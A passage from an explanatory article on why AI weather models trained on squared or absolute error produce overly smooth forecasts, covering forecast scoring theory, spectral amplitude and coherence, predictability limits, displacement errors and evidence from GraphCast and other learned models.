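The asset's value is the square of a normally distributed quantity, so it is usually small and occasionally very large. Its median is 0.455 times its mean. A fourth forecaster, who knew the process and reported the median, had an average absolute error of 0.86. Knowing the process therefore still helped under absolute error, but the forecaster who reported the mean had given the forecast that minimizes expected squared error instead.

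Stranger forecasts do well under other popular scores. If the score divides each error by the outcome, as percentage error does, the constant 0.05 again does better than the other forecasts, and a forecast of practically zero does better still. If the score divides by the forecast instead, the constant 5 scores 0.87, better than the conditional mean's 0.97. Percentage error is common in business. In three of the four surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. Weather research relies much more on squared error, which appeared in 58 of the 63 forecasting papers that *Monthly Weather Review* published in 2008.

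Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters which quantity to report or telling them in advance which score will be used. Patton argues that naming the quantity is not enough, because scores that are all consistent for that quantity can rank imperfect forecasters differently.

Some quantities are not elicitable, meaning that no score is strictly consistent for them. If two probability distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, any mixture of them must have that value too. Variance does not meet this condition. A wind certain to be 10 m/s and a wind certain to be 30 m/s both have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 100 m²/s². Fissler and colleagues point out that a score can still be consistent for the mean and variance together.

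Someone who wants a forecast that could actually happen might aim for the mode, the most likely outcome. With a fixed list of outcomes, a loss of 0 for the right answer and 1 for any wrong one leads to the mode. This loss doesn't work for weather maps, which vary continuously and never repeat exactly, so every forecast would have a loss of 1. Gneiting left open whether another loss could give the mode of a continuous quantity. Fissler and colleagues report that later research showed that, in general, none can.

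### Medians and quantiles as maps

In the earlier example of a storm that drops 10 mm of rain on one of three towns, each town has a two-in-three chance of staying dry, so the median is zero in all three. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is therefore no rain anywhere, with a total error of 10 mm. Forecasting 10 mm in one town and none in the others has an expected total error of 13.3 mm, as does forecasting the mean in all three.

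The 90% quantile is 10 mm in every town, because each town's probability of staying dry is less than 0.9. That map has 30 mm of rain in total, three times what will fall. Neither map can happen. Choosing another level wouldn't help, because every quantile below two-thirds gives a dry map and every quantile above it gives a map with rain in all three towns. Like squared error, these losses treat each place separately.

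A median map can be sharper than a mean map. Suppose the temperature is 5°C behind a cold front and 15°C ahead of it, and the front is equally likely to lie anywhere along a 300 km stretch. The mean temperature rises gradually over the whole 300 km. The median jumps from 5 to 15°C at the midpoint, because 5°C is more likely on one side and 15°C on the other. Training on absolute error, which gives the median, therefore preserves the edge of a large feature whose position is roughly known, but it can erase a small storm that is unlikely at any one place.

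If the predictive distribution is symmetric, its mean and median coincide, so the ideal forecast is equally smooth under absolute error and squared error. Rainfall distributions are far from symmetric. In *Beyond MSE*, van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026) compared losses on Dutch radar maps, using one network design to forecast rain up to an hour ahead. They trained one version on squared error, another on absolute error, and a third on quantile loss at three levels. The third version outputs three maps for each time, one per level, all trained against the same observed map. The table shows how well each map identified rain of at least 10 mm per hour.

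| Forecast map | Heavy rain caught | Heavy-rain forecasts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7% | 76% |
| Absolute error | 11% | 68% |
| Quantile loss, median | 14% | 65% |
| Quantile loss, 90% | 46% | 79% |
| Quantile loss, 95% | 56% | 83% |

The upper quantiles caught much more of the heavy rain but gave more false alarms. The increase in false alarms was larger for lighter rain. At a threshold of 0.5 mm per hour, the 95% map caught nearly all the rain, but 49% of its rain forecasts were wrong, compared with 33% for the squared-error map. A high quantile is useful as a warning of what could happen at each place, but the map as a whole is not a useful picture of the coming weather.

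Of the two networks with a single output, the one trained on squared error had the lower squared error and the one trained on absolute error had the lower absolute error, as the theory predicts. The median map from the third network had lower squared and absolute errors than either. Its squared error was 8.6% below that of the network trained on squared error, whereas an ideal network trained that way would have done at least as well as the median map on that measure. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon suggest that learning the upper quantiles helped the third network find more informative patterns. They had also chosen the weights of the three quantile levels to give the median map a low squared error on separate validation data, which may account for some of the difference.

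### GraphCast with absolute error

Some learned weather models already use absolute error, including the small versions of Aurora, a global forecasting model, in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026). To test directly how much changing the loss affects blurring, Subich and colleagues continued training a finished GraphCast model in two ways. One version kept squared error and the other switched to absolute error. Both used the same weights for each variable and height, and the same schedule, which lengthened the rollout from one six-hour step to twelve.

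Both versions still smoothed the fine scales too much. At longer lead times, the absolute-error version was moderately sharper at wavenumbers 32 to 200 (wavelengths of about 1,250 km down to 200 km). Features with roughly known positions, like the front in the example above, may account for some of this gain, but the experiment did not test this.

Subich and colleagues also combined forecasts with different starting times into small ensembles and scored them with the CRPS, which compares a forecast distribution with the observed value. The absolute-error version scored better than the squared-error version in all twelve comparisons (four variables at lead times of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 days). Improvements ranged from 0.2% to about 5% and were largest for humidity. Part of the advantage may come from the choice of score, because the CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error.

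Subich and colleagues explain the remaining blur by arguing that a model with the lowest absolute error predicts the median, which should also be smoother than the real weather because fine scales are less predictable than coarse ones. They write "mean" in one sentence, but their next remark, about the "median future", shows that they are referring to the median. Their argument is an intuition rather than a proof, and the cold front is an exception. It does hold where the possible values at each point lie symmetrically around their mean, because the median map is then the same as the mean map.

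## Why small scales lose their strength first

Each of the waves that make up a weather map has its own forecast strength that minimizes squared error. The harder a wave is to predict, the lower that strength is. Fine details become unpredictable sooner than large weather systems, so they fade from the forecast first.

### The best strength for an imperfect forecast

Suppose an outcome *y* has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A forecast *x* also averages zero, has a standard deviation of *s*, and has a correlation of $\rho$ with the outcome. Multiplying out the square gives

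$$E(x-y)^2=s^2+1-2s\rho$$

Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number changes *s* but not $\rho$. For a fixed positive correlation, the expected error is lowest at

$$s=\rho$$

where it equals 1 − $\rho^2$. The forecast should therefore vary as much as the outcome only if the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of 0.6, a full-strength forecast (*s* = 1) has an expected squared error of 0.8, and shrinking it to *s* = 0.6 lowers the error to 0.64. At correlations below 0.5, a full-strength forecast has an error above 1, so it would be better to forecast the average every time.

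In *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, Goeber and Wilson give the same rule for physics-based models. A forecaster who cares only about RMSE should reduce the forecast's variability by (1 − *R*) × 100%, where *R* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is 40%.

The conditional mean follows this rule automatically. In the earlier example of a season with certain and uncertain days, the standard deviation was 2 m/s for the ideal forecasts and 6 m/s for the wind. That ratio, 1/3, is also the correlation between the forecasts and the wind. A forecast that follows the rule isn't necessarily the conditional mean, because anyone can rescale a forecast until *s* equals $\rho$, however little of the available information it uses.

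### The same rule at every wavenumber

Subich and colleagues extend this calculation to the whole globe. Each total wavenumber *n* has 2*n* + 1 spherical harmonics, which are patterns with the same scale but different arrangements of highs and lows. The coefficient $x_{n,l}$ gives the strength and position of one pattern in the forecast, and $y_{n,l}$ does the same for the real map.

The product of two different harmonics averages to zero over the globe. If one squares the difference between two maps and averages it by area, all the products of different patterns therefore vanish. With suitably scaled coefficients, this leaves

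$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_n\sum_l|x_{n,l}-y_{n,l}|^2$$

By Parseval's theorem, the squared error summed over points equals the squared error summed over waves. The loss therefore has a separate term for each spatial scale, even though scale does not appear in its formula.

Write $P_n(x)$ and $P_n(y)$ for the power of the forecast and the real map at wavenumber *n*, which is the sum of the squared coefficients. The coherence $C_n$ is the correlation between the two sets of coefficients. Multiplying out the squares gives

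$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_n\Big[P_n(x)+P_n(y)-2\,C_n\sqrt{P_n(x)\,P_n(y)}\Big]$$

Each term has the same form as the error of a single variable, with the square root of the power in place of the standard deviation and the coherence in place of the correlation. For a fixed positive coherence, the error is therefore lowest at

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_n(x)}{P_n(y)}}=C_n$$

The left-hand side is the amplitude ratio, which is the amplitude of the forecast waves divided by that of the real ones. Minimising squared error makes this ratio equal to the coherence. If a model's 400 km waves have a coherence of 0.7 with the real ones, they should have 70% of the real amplitude and 49% of the real power.

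Nothing in the derivation is specific to weather. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for models that emulate the climates of potentially habitable exoplanets, states that the best amplitude at each scale is the true amplitude multiplied by the coherence.

For an ideal forecast, this rule agrees with the result of Garg and colleagues that the missing power is the unpredictable variance. The forecast keeps a share $C_n^2$ of the power, so the unpredictable share is 1 − $C_n^2$, or 51% in the example above.

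Subich and colleagues' version also applies to imperfect models, because it uses the coherence that a model actually achieves. They tracked the amplitude ratio and the coherence while a 1° version of GraphCast was training, for temperature about 1.5 km up at wavenumber 100, a wavelength of 400 km. After a rapid adjustment from random outputs, the two stayed close together. The waves weakened at first, then partly recovered as the model learned to predict them. When the rollouts grew to three days, the waves at the longer lead times weakened again.

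Subich and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks learn to smooth fine scales faster than they learn to predict them. A model can therefore lose detail that was predictable. Better training can recover this detail, but not detail that the starting state doesn't determine.

### How errors spread from small scales to large

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to calculate how long each scale of motion stays predictable. He found limits of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for large weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

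A rough argument starts from the time a swirl of air, or eddy, takes to turn over, which is approximately its size divided by the variation in wind speed across it. As eddies get smaller, this variation usually shrinks more slowly than their size, so small eddies turn over faster.

How much faster depends on the energy spectrum. If energy falls with wavenumber to the power 5/3, halving an eddy's size reduces its turnover time to 63%. Suppose an error at one scale needs about one turnover time to disrupt eddies twice as large. If the error starts at an extremely fine scale, the time it needs to reach an eddy of a given size is then about

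$$1+0.63+0.40+0.25+\dots\approx2.7$$

turnover times of that eddy. The sum stays finite however many steps it has. Confining the initial error to ever finer scales therefore adds less and less time, and the forecast has an absolute limit.

If energy falls as the inverse cube of the wavenumber, eddies of all sizes take the same time to turn over. Each halving of the initial error's scale then extends the predictable period by the same amount, so there is no absolute limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach. The error still disrupts small eddies before large ones.

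*Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) reviews later work on this theory. The real spectrum is close to the cube law for large weather systems and to the 5/3 law at the mesoscale (features from a few kilometres to several hundred kilometres across). In regional models fine enough to simulate thunderstorms, errors grow fastest at the smallest scales, and mesoscale predictability disappears within hours.

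Garg and colleagues also attribute the loss of fine detail to faster error growth at small scales, but their growth-rate formula doesn't fully support this. It uses the square of the wavenumber instead of the cube that the turnover argument gives. Under the cube-law spectrum, errors in their formula grow more slowly at small scales, whereas in the theory Judt describes, they grow equally fast at all scales.

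The main objection to Lorenz's model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that its equations describe two-dimensional flow while its best-known results assume a 5/3 spectrum. Judt reports that more sophisticated turbulence models confirmed the theory, but that in more realistic flows errors tend to grow at all scales at once. Even then, small scales can become unpredictable first, because they have much less variance and a smaller error is enough to overwhelm them.

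Judt tested the theory with a global physics-based model on a 4 km grid. One simulation served as the truth. Three others started from its state on different dates in October 2012, with random temperature changes of about 0.01 K, far smaller than any error in real observations. For about two days, the differences grew mainly through thunderstorms and other mesoscale processes, much as the theory predicts for a 5/3 spectrum. From day 2 to day 13, they grew with the large weather systems of the middle latitudes, as the theory predicts for the cube law. The average limit of predictability was two to three weeks.

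These simulations cover a single three-week period. They also give an upper bound, because the model was identical in every run and the starting state was almost perfect. *Forecast error growth* (2024) reports a similar contrast from other twin experiments. Errors grew faster and levelled off sooner at wavenumbers of 10 and above (wavelengths up to 4,000 km) than at 9 and below.

Real forecasts start with larger errors. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues examined winds in the middle of the atmosphere in ECMWF's ensemble forecast from 26 June 2021 in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). At a wavelength of 400 km, the spread between ensemble members was already at its maximum at the start and stayed constant for five days. At 4,000 and 40,000 km, it grew during the forecast.

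Chen and colleagues used only one starting date, which they chose for its strong thunderstorms over North America. Even when the spread is constant, some features at that scale can be predictable, because wind patterns tied to mountains and coasts appear in every member. Still, for waves of a few hundred kilometres, much of the uncertainty may come from the starting state rather than from later growth.

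### The double penalty for a misplaced wave

Fine detail can also become unpredictable because a larger system carries it to the wrong place. If a forecast puts a cyclone 100 km too far east, it puts the cyclone's front too far east as well. The error may be small compared with the cyclone but large enough that the forecast front and the real one don't overlap.

Hoffman et al. (1995), in *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors*, proposed splitting forecast error into three parts: displacement, amplitude and a residual. To measure displacement, they moved the forecast to best fit the real map and calculated how much of the error this removed.

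*Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors for Model Skill Assessment and Objective Analysis* (Hoffman, 1998), a later report for NASA, applied the idea to a five-day forecast from March 1993. The method could only shift the forecast and correct its values, both smoothly and at large scales. For sea-level pressure, these changes accounted for 74% of the squared error after 12 hours and 95% after five days. For potential vorticity, which measures the rotation and layering of the air and has more fine structure, the shares were 41% and 76%. Displacement alone would account for less, because the method also corrected the values and used the known outcome to find the best fit.

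A single wave shows how displacement affects different scales. Let the real wave be *A* cos(*kx*), where *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength, and let the forecast have the same wave displaced by a distance *d*. The squared error, averaged over a wavelength, is

$$A^2\,(1-\cos kd)$$

If the forecast omits the wave, the error is the wave's variance, *A*²/2. If it includes the wave but displaces it by a quarter of a wavelength, the error is *A*², twice as large. This is the double penalty from the three-town example. At half a wavelength, the forecast has crests where the real wave has troughs, and the error reaches 2*A*².

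The displaced wave and the omitted wave have equal errors when cos *kd* = 1/2, so *kd* = π/3 and *d* is one sixth of the wavelength. Beyond that distance, omitting the wave gives the lower error. The limit is 667 km for a 4,000 km wave and 67 km for a 400 km wave. This limit corresponds to the correlation of 0.5 in the single-variable example, because the correlation between a wave and its displaced copy is cos *kd*.

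Garg and colleagues put the limit at about half a wavelength, which is three times the correct value. They use the same formula for a displaced wave but give the mean squared error from omitting the wave as *A*² instead of *A*²/2. Even with that error, the limit would be a quarter of a wavelength.

They also overstate how much more squared error a 50 km displacement causes at wavenumber 200 than at wavenumber 5. Their ratio of 1,600 comes from an approximation for small displacements, in which the error grows with the square of *kd*. At wavenumber 200 the wavelength is 200 km, so a 50 km displacement is a quarter of a wavelength, which is too large for the approximation. The full formula gives a ratio of about 1,300.

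Goeber and Wilson obtained a similar limit for a more realistic shape, a short pulse on top of a long wave, like a front within a large weather system. Leaving out the pulse gave a lower RMSE than misplacing it by more than about a fifth of the pulse's wavelength. They also considered a block of rain that covers half an area. The forecast block must overlap more than three quarters of the real one to have a lower RMSE than a forecast of half the block's rainfall at every point in the area.

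The double penalty also affects physics-based models, and ECMWF's *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* describes it as a particular problem for models with grids close to 1 km. It makes evaluations of physics-based models harder to interpret but doesn't change the models' equations. When a network is trained on squared error, however, each misplaced wave pushes it towards predicting weaker waves.

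### A position error of 100 km

A learned model usually doesn't have to choose between a full-strength wave and none, because it can reduce the amplitude. Suppose the wave's position follows a normal distribution around its expected position, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The conditional mean is the average of all the displaced waves. Displacements to the left and right are equally likely, so the average wave stays in the expected position, but partial cancellation reduces its amplitude to

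$$A\,e^{-(k\sigma)^2/2}$$

The exponential factor also equals the average of cos *kd*, which is the average correlation between a wave in the expected position and the real wave. The amplitude ratio that minimizes squared error again equals this correlation.

The table gives the results for a standard deviation of 100 km. Errors are in multiples of the wave's variance, so omitting the wave always gives an error of 1.

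| Wavelength | Best amplitude ratio | Error at full strength | Error at best amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 km | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 400 km | 0.29 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| 200 km | 0.007 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The same uncertainty in position hardly affects a 4,000 km wave but almost eliminates a 200 km one. At wavelengths below about 530 km, forecasting a wave at full strength gives a larger expected error than omitting it. At 400 km, even the best amplitude reduces the error by only about 8% compared with omission, so a network gains little from forecasting the wave.

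Position errors of this size are realistic. Han and Szunyogh (2018), in *A Technique for the Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, measured how far forecasts misplaced the rain and snow of winter storms. The average distance was about 40 km at the start of the forecast, 110 km after one day, 250 km after three days and 750 km after a week. A standard deviation of 100 km in each direction gives an average distance of 125 km, slightly more than the one-day average in the study.

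Their three-day figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 200 km. With that position error, the best amplitude ratio is 0.45 for a 1,000 km wave and 0.007 for a 400 km wave. This ratio depends only on the position error divided by the wavelength, so doubling the position error has the same effect as halving the wavelength.

A single storm is a combination of many waves, and the short ones give it a sharp peak. Suppose a round storm has 40 mm of rainfall at its centre, falling off outwards along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 km. If its position is uncertain by 100 km in each direction, the mean map shows a peak of 20 mm. If the uncertainty is 200 km, the peak is 8 mm. The total rainfall stays the same but covers a larger area.

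In these examples, only the position is uncertain. Real storms also vary in shape and strength, which usually weakens the fine waves in the mean further, so one can't infer a position error directly from a forecast's spectrum. Garg and colleagues try to do so for learned models' five-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up. The forecasts have half the real power at a wavelength of roughly 500 km, and Garg and colleagues infer position errors of at least 250 km from this. In the normal-distribution example, an error of only 66 km would remove half the power at that wavelength.

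Both figures are lower than Han and Szunyogh's measurements suggest for day 5, since they already found an average error of 250 km on day 3. If the 500 km waves were misplaced that far, an ideal forecast would retain only about 0.2% of their power. The discrepancy may arise because rain from winter storms is harder to place than pressure patterns higher up, or because the learned models keep more fine detail than squared error would justify.

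## How much detail trained weather models lose, and how the loss grows with lead time

GraphCast's maps lose fine detail from the first six-hour step, and the loss spreads to larger features as the lead time grows. By day 5, waves 1,250 km long have three-quarters of their real power. Other learned models show a similar pattern. How quickly a model blurs depends on the length of its time step and how many steps its training loss covers.

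### A year of GraphCast forecasts

Subich and colleagues ran GraphCast for 2022, a year outside its training data, and compared its forecasts with the initial states of HRES forecasts. They calculated the amplitude ratio and the coherence at every total wavenumber for each variable and height. They averaged the results with the weights from GraphCast's loss, so each variable counted as much in the measurement as in training.

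The fine scales were already significantly too weak after six hours, and they weakened further as the forecasts went on. Subich and colleagues measured the effective resolution, the smallest scale at which a model still behaves realistically, by finding the wavenumber at which the forecasts had lost 25% of the real power (an amplitude ratio of 0.87). In the five-day forecasts, this was wavenumber 32, which is a wavelength of about 1,250 km, or 22 times the shortest wave that GraphCast's grid can represent.

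The 25% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as Subich and colleagues acknowledge. Garg and colleagues use 50%, which would give a finer effective resolution for the same forecast. Physics-based models also have an effective resolution coarser than their grid, but for other reasons, such as the artificial damping that keeps their calculations stable.

Squared error is lowest when the amplitude ratio equals the coherence. An ideal model with an amplitude ratio of 0.87 would therefore have a coherence of 0.87, and the missing quarter of the power would be the part it could not predict. In the 1° version of GraphCast, the amplitude ratio stayed close to the coherence during training, at least for temperature waves 400 km long. Much of GraphCast's blur therefore lowers its training loss, given how well the network can predict each scale.

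### Weak storms and realistic temperatures

Tropical cyclones are small and intense, so blurring affects them badly. Subich and colleagues compared GraphCast's forecasts from 20 June to 19 September 2022 with a database of observed cyclones. The storms were already too weak in the HRES starting states. They were weaker still in GraphCast's forecasts, and the shortfall grew with lead time.

The forecast positions were much better than the intensities. Five days ahead, GraphCast placed Hurricane Ian, the strongest Atlantic storm of 2022, within about 125 km of its actual position, but made it unrealistically weak. Winds on scales of thousands of kilometres steer a cyclone, and GraphCast predicts these winds well. If 125 km were the average position error, the standard deviation would be 100 km, the value that halved the storm's peak in the earlier rainfall example. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues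 also list weak tropical cyclones among the systematic errors of current learned models.

Subich and colleagues also compared forecast surface wind speeds with observations from North American weather stations, percentile by percentile. In winter, the 98th percentile was about 11.5 m/s in the observations and 10 m/s in the HRES starting states. GraphCast's five-day forecasts were noticeably weaker than the HRES states at every percentile, especially in summer.

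GraphCast's light winds were also too weak, probably because it predicts the two wind components instead of wind speed. Averaging wind speed itself would usually lower the high values and raise the low ones, but each component's positive and negative values partly cancel in the mean, even on calm days.

*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a comparison of learned and physics-based models, instead treats such wind errors as evidence that learned models have difficulty learning how variables vary together. Imperfect learning may contribute, but a model that had learned these relationships perfectly would still give wind speeds that were too low if it output the mean of each wind component.

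Temperature two metres above the ground is an exception. GraphCast's forecasts of it show very little smoothing, and their hot and cold extremes are realistic. Subich and colleagues attribute this to terrain. A mountain top is almost always colder than the valley below it, and the model always receives the height of the ground as an input. Much of the fine pattern is therefore predictable, and the conditional mean retains it. Because terrain alone could supply much of the fine detail, a realistic spectrum of surface temperature is weak evidence that a model can forecast small weather features.

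### Ten models up to fifteen days ahead

Garg and colleagues ran ten learned models from the same ERA5 starting states on 30 dates across all four seasons. They compared the power spectra of the forecasts, up to 15 days ahead, with those of ERA5. They computed the spectra with a flat-map approximation to the spherical harmonics, but its errors mostly cancel when one spectrum is divided by another.

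Garg and colleagues' main example is the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. At day 1, the ratio of forecast power to real power was close to 1 up to about wavenumber 150, a wavelength of 270 km. The ratio fell below 0.5 near wavenumber 80 (500 km) at day 5, and near wavenumber 30 (1,300 km) at day 15. These figures are for the seven models they class as trained on squared error: AIFS, Aurora, FengWu, FuXi, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and SFNO. Most of these models also lost 5% to 15% of the atmosphere's total kinetic energy over 15 days. This loss is much smaller than the loss at fine scales because large weather systems contain most of the energy.

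The other three models kept their small-scale power. FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS use losses based on the CRPS, the score for forecast distributions. Atlas is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a different possible forecast each time. Atlas's forecasts had too much power at fine scales, and the excess grew with lead time.

Garg and colleagues summarise each spectrum with an index that is 1 for a perfect match over wavenumbers 1 to 200. It is

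$$1-\tfrac12\,\overline{\left|\log_{10}\frac{\text{forecast power}}{\text{real power}}\right|}$$

where the bar is an average over wavenumbers. FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS scored above 0.94 at day 5. The index is forgiving, however. A model that lost half its power at every wavenumber from 101 to 200 and matched ERA5 everywhere else would still score 0.925. The plotted spectra are therefore better evidence than the index that these two models stayed sharp.

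As Garg and colleagues note, their comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss for any single model, because they used finished models whose network design, data and training procedure also vary. AIFS and AIFS-ENS come closest to a controlled comparison. Garg and colleagues list the same type and size of network, data sources and rollout strategy for both, but AIFS was trained with squared error and AIFS-ENS with a CRPS loss. AIFS-ENS also adds random noise inside the network, so the loss is not the only difference.

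The classification of the seven blurred models is also doubtful, because other descriptions of Pangu-Weather and FuXi give absolute error as their training loss, and some small versions of Aurora used it too. Training on absolute error leads a model to forecast the median, and maps of medians are often too smooth as well. The version of GraphCast that Subich and colleagues retrained on absolute error still produced blurred forecasts. The ten-model comparison is therefore better evidence about losses that compare a single forecast with the outcome point by point than about squared error in particular. Most deterministic learned models use a loss of this kind, according to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

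Two of the models don't fit the general pattern neatly. Garg and colleagues describe Pangu-Weather's day-1 spectrum as too weak beyond wavenumber 150, but also report an excess at high wavenumbers on the same day. FengWu's spectrum was badly inflated by day 15. Its index was only 0.078, which means forecast and real power differed by a factor of about 70 on average. Garg and colleagues attribute FengWu's behaviour to an unstable rollout, and an unstable model can produce false detail even if its loss favours smooth maps.

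In the more recent *WP-MIP*, the learned models' maps were also unphysically smooth. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues collected 122 ten-day forecasts per model, started three days apart throughout 2024. They chose 2024 because many learned models were trained on data through 2022 and then trained further on later data. In one part of the project, every model starts from the same ECMWF state, so differences in starting data cannot explain why one model is smoother than another. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues add that later development has reduced the excessive smoothing of the first learned models.

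### Feeding a mean back in

A five-day GraphCast forecast takes 20 steps, and after the first two, the input consists entirely of GraphCast's own output. Even if every step produced a conditional mean, the final map would in general be the conditional mean five days ahead only if the rule for one step were linear.

Write $X_0$ for the starting state and $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the next two states. Let *m*(*x*) be the mean of the next state when the present state is *x*, and assume that earlier states add no further information about the future. The mean two steps ahead is then

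$$E[X_2|X_0=x]=E\big[m(X_1)\,\big|\,X_0=x\big]$$

To calculate it, one applies the rule to every possible $X_1$ and averages the results. A rollout averages the possible values of $X_1$ before applying the rule:

$$m\big(m(x)\big)=m\big(E[X_1|X_0=x]\big)$$

If the rule is linear, *m*(*x*) = *a* + *bx*, both calculations give *a* + *b m*(*x*). The same holds for any number of steps, so chaining one-step means gives the correct long-range mean.

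ECMWF's demonstration of chaos uses a nonlinear calculator rule that squares a number and subtracts 2. Suppose a coin toss then adds or subtracts 0.5. The coin toss averages to zero, so the one-step mean is *m*(*x*) = *x*² − 2. Starting from 1, the next number is −0.5 or −1.5, with a mean of −1. The mean of the number after that is −1.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Averaging these gives a true two-step mean of −0.75, but a rollout feeds −1 back into the rule and gets −1.

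The gap of 0.25 is the variance that the coin toss adds. For any smooth rule, the gap is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,m''\big(m(x)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1|X_0=x)$$

where *m*″ measures how sharply the rule curves. The gap after two steps is therefore small if the first step adds little uncertainty, or if the rule is nearly straight over the range of possible states.

Even a tiny uncertainty can matter over many steps. Suppose there is no coin toss, but the forecaster knows the starting number only to within 0.0001. After about 20 steps, the possible numbers have spread across the whole range from −2 to 2, and their mean is close to zero. A rollout never settles down to that long-range mean, because the one-step mean is still almost exactly *x*² − 2. It keeps swinging across the full range and follows one possible future, much as a physics-based model does.

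A learned model with a short time step could therefore stay fairly sharp if it were trained to predict only one step ahead. It would still lose any detail that is unpredictable within that step, and this loss of detail could compound over repeated steps.

### How far ahead the training loss looks

Many developers include rollouts in training, which changes the target. If the loss adds the squared errors one and two steps ahead, each term is lowest at the conditional mean for its lead time, so the ideal model would give the one-step mean after one step and the two-step mean after two.

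A single network can't always make the best forecast from both a real value and its own earlier forecast. In the coin-toss example, a model that starts from 1 should first forecast −1 and then −0.75. But if the starting number really is −1, the best next forecast is −1. The network receives −1 as input in both cases, so its forecast has to be a compromise.

A blurred map from an earlier forecast step looks different from a real starting state, so a flexible network can learn to treat the two differently. For example, it could advance a real state by six hours but make a slightly blurred map blurrier.

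This argument is consistent with the finding by Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025), in *On the effective resolution of AI weather models*, that an ideal, perfectly trained model follows the mean of the predictive distribution over the lead times included in its loss. In a later summary in *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models*, Selz, Allen and colleagues (2026) say that the model "approximately" follows this mean. The qualification fits the coin-toss example, where one network cannot match both means exactly.

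On this account, GraphCast should approximate the conditional mean up to three days ahead, the longest lead time it was trained on. Beyond three days, the loss doesn't directly require the forecast to be the mean for that lead time, yet GraphCast's blur kept growing between days 5 and 10. The network may keep smoothing its own output as it learned to do during training, but the measurements don't establish this.

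Selz and colleagues tested their argument on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and several learned models, including two versions of Aurora and four Pangu-Weather networks with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A one-day forecast takes 24 steps with the 1-hour Pangu-Weather network but one step with the 24-hour network, whose loss covers the whole day. If the argument is right, an ideal 24-hour network should produce the mean for that day, while the rollout of the 1-hour network may stay sharper. In their poster, *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, they add that a physics-based ensemble can approximate the target distribution. Researchers can therefore compare a learned model's map with the ensemble mean to check how close the model comes to its theoretical target.

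### Training with and without rollouts

An experiment at Deutscher Wetterdienst, the German weather service, tested the effect of rollout training more directly. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned model that has been fully operational there since 2 March 2026. The model has a 13 km grid, is trained with a weighted squared-error loss and forecasts in three-hour steps.

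Before settling on this design, the developers took a version with a 52 km grid that they had already trained on single three-hour steps. They trained it for another 10,000 updates with a loss covering eight successive steps, or 24 hours, then ran forecasts twice a day for June 2025, up to 180 hours ahead. The new version's forecasts had less power at scales below 1,000 km than the original's.

Göcke and colleagues therefore left rollouts out of the operational model's training. They also preferred a three-hour step to the usual six, because fewer small features become unpredictable in three hours. Both choices follow from the idea that a model trained on squared error removes the features it cannot predict at the lead times included in its loss.

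The extra training also involved more adjustments, so the rollout wasn't the only thing that changed in the experiment. However, the 400 km temperature waves in the 1° version of GraphCast also weakened as its training rollouts grew longer. Because two different networks showed the same effect, it is more likely that the rollout caused the smoothing.

Avoiding rollouts did not clearly improve standard scores and may have worsened them. The 52 km version with rollout training had a lower RMSE than ICON, the service's physics-based model, for most variables above the surface in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. The operational version was better than ICON for most surface variables in the first few days, but worse for surface pressure after about day 2. These results come from different grids and periods, so they don't show how much of the difference was due to rollout training.

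Models trained on single steps can blur too. SFNO, which Garg and colleagues list as trained on single steps, is one of the blurred models in the ten-model comparison. A system that forecasts satellite images is a more detailed example, and its forecasts blur within hours.

Kimpara, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space*, trained networks on squared error, without rollouts, to predict images from a satellite that views about a fifth of the Earth's surface. The networks forecast clouds every ten minutes on a 10 km grid. Kimpara and colleagues tested them on four forecasts a day from 13 June to 9 July 2025 and computed the spectra from an infrared channel that indicates cloud-top temperature.

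At scales above 1,000 km, the main network's forecasts had close to the observed power at both one and three hours. Below 100 km, they were significantly too smooth, and more so at three hours. One hour ahead, the network's spectrum was comparable to that of MPAS, a physics-based model, down to about 20 km. By three hours, the network's forecasts had lost detail, while the MPAS spectrum had barely changed.

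Kimpara and colleagues attribute the growing blur to smoothing that builds up as the network processes its own output. The main network blurred small clouds even though it also received large-scale weather fields from ERA5. A second network without these fields produced smoother output overall but added false detail at scales of around 50 km. Kimpara and colleagues expected rollout training to reduce the false detail but increase the smoothing, so they didn't use it for either network.

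### When a mean breaks the equations

Smoothing also affects the physical relationships between variables. If every possible future obeys the same nonlinear equations, the average of those futures generally does not. Ding, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation*, write the equations as a rule *N* that gives the rate of change of a state *u*. The average state then changes at the rate

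$$\frac{d}{dt}E[u]=N\big(E[u]\big)+\Big(E[N(u)]-N\big(E[u]\big)\Big)$$

where all averages are conditional on the starting state. The term in large brackets is the same kind of gap that separates a rollout from the true long-range mean. For a linear rule, it is zero.

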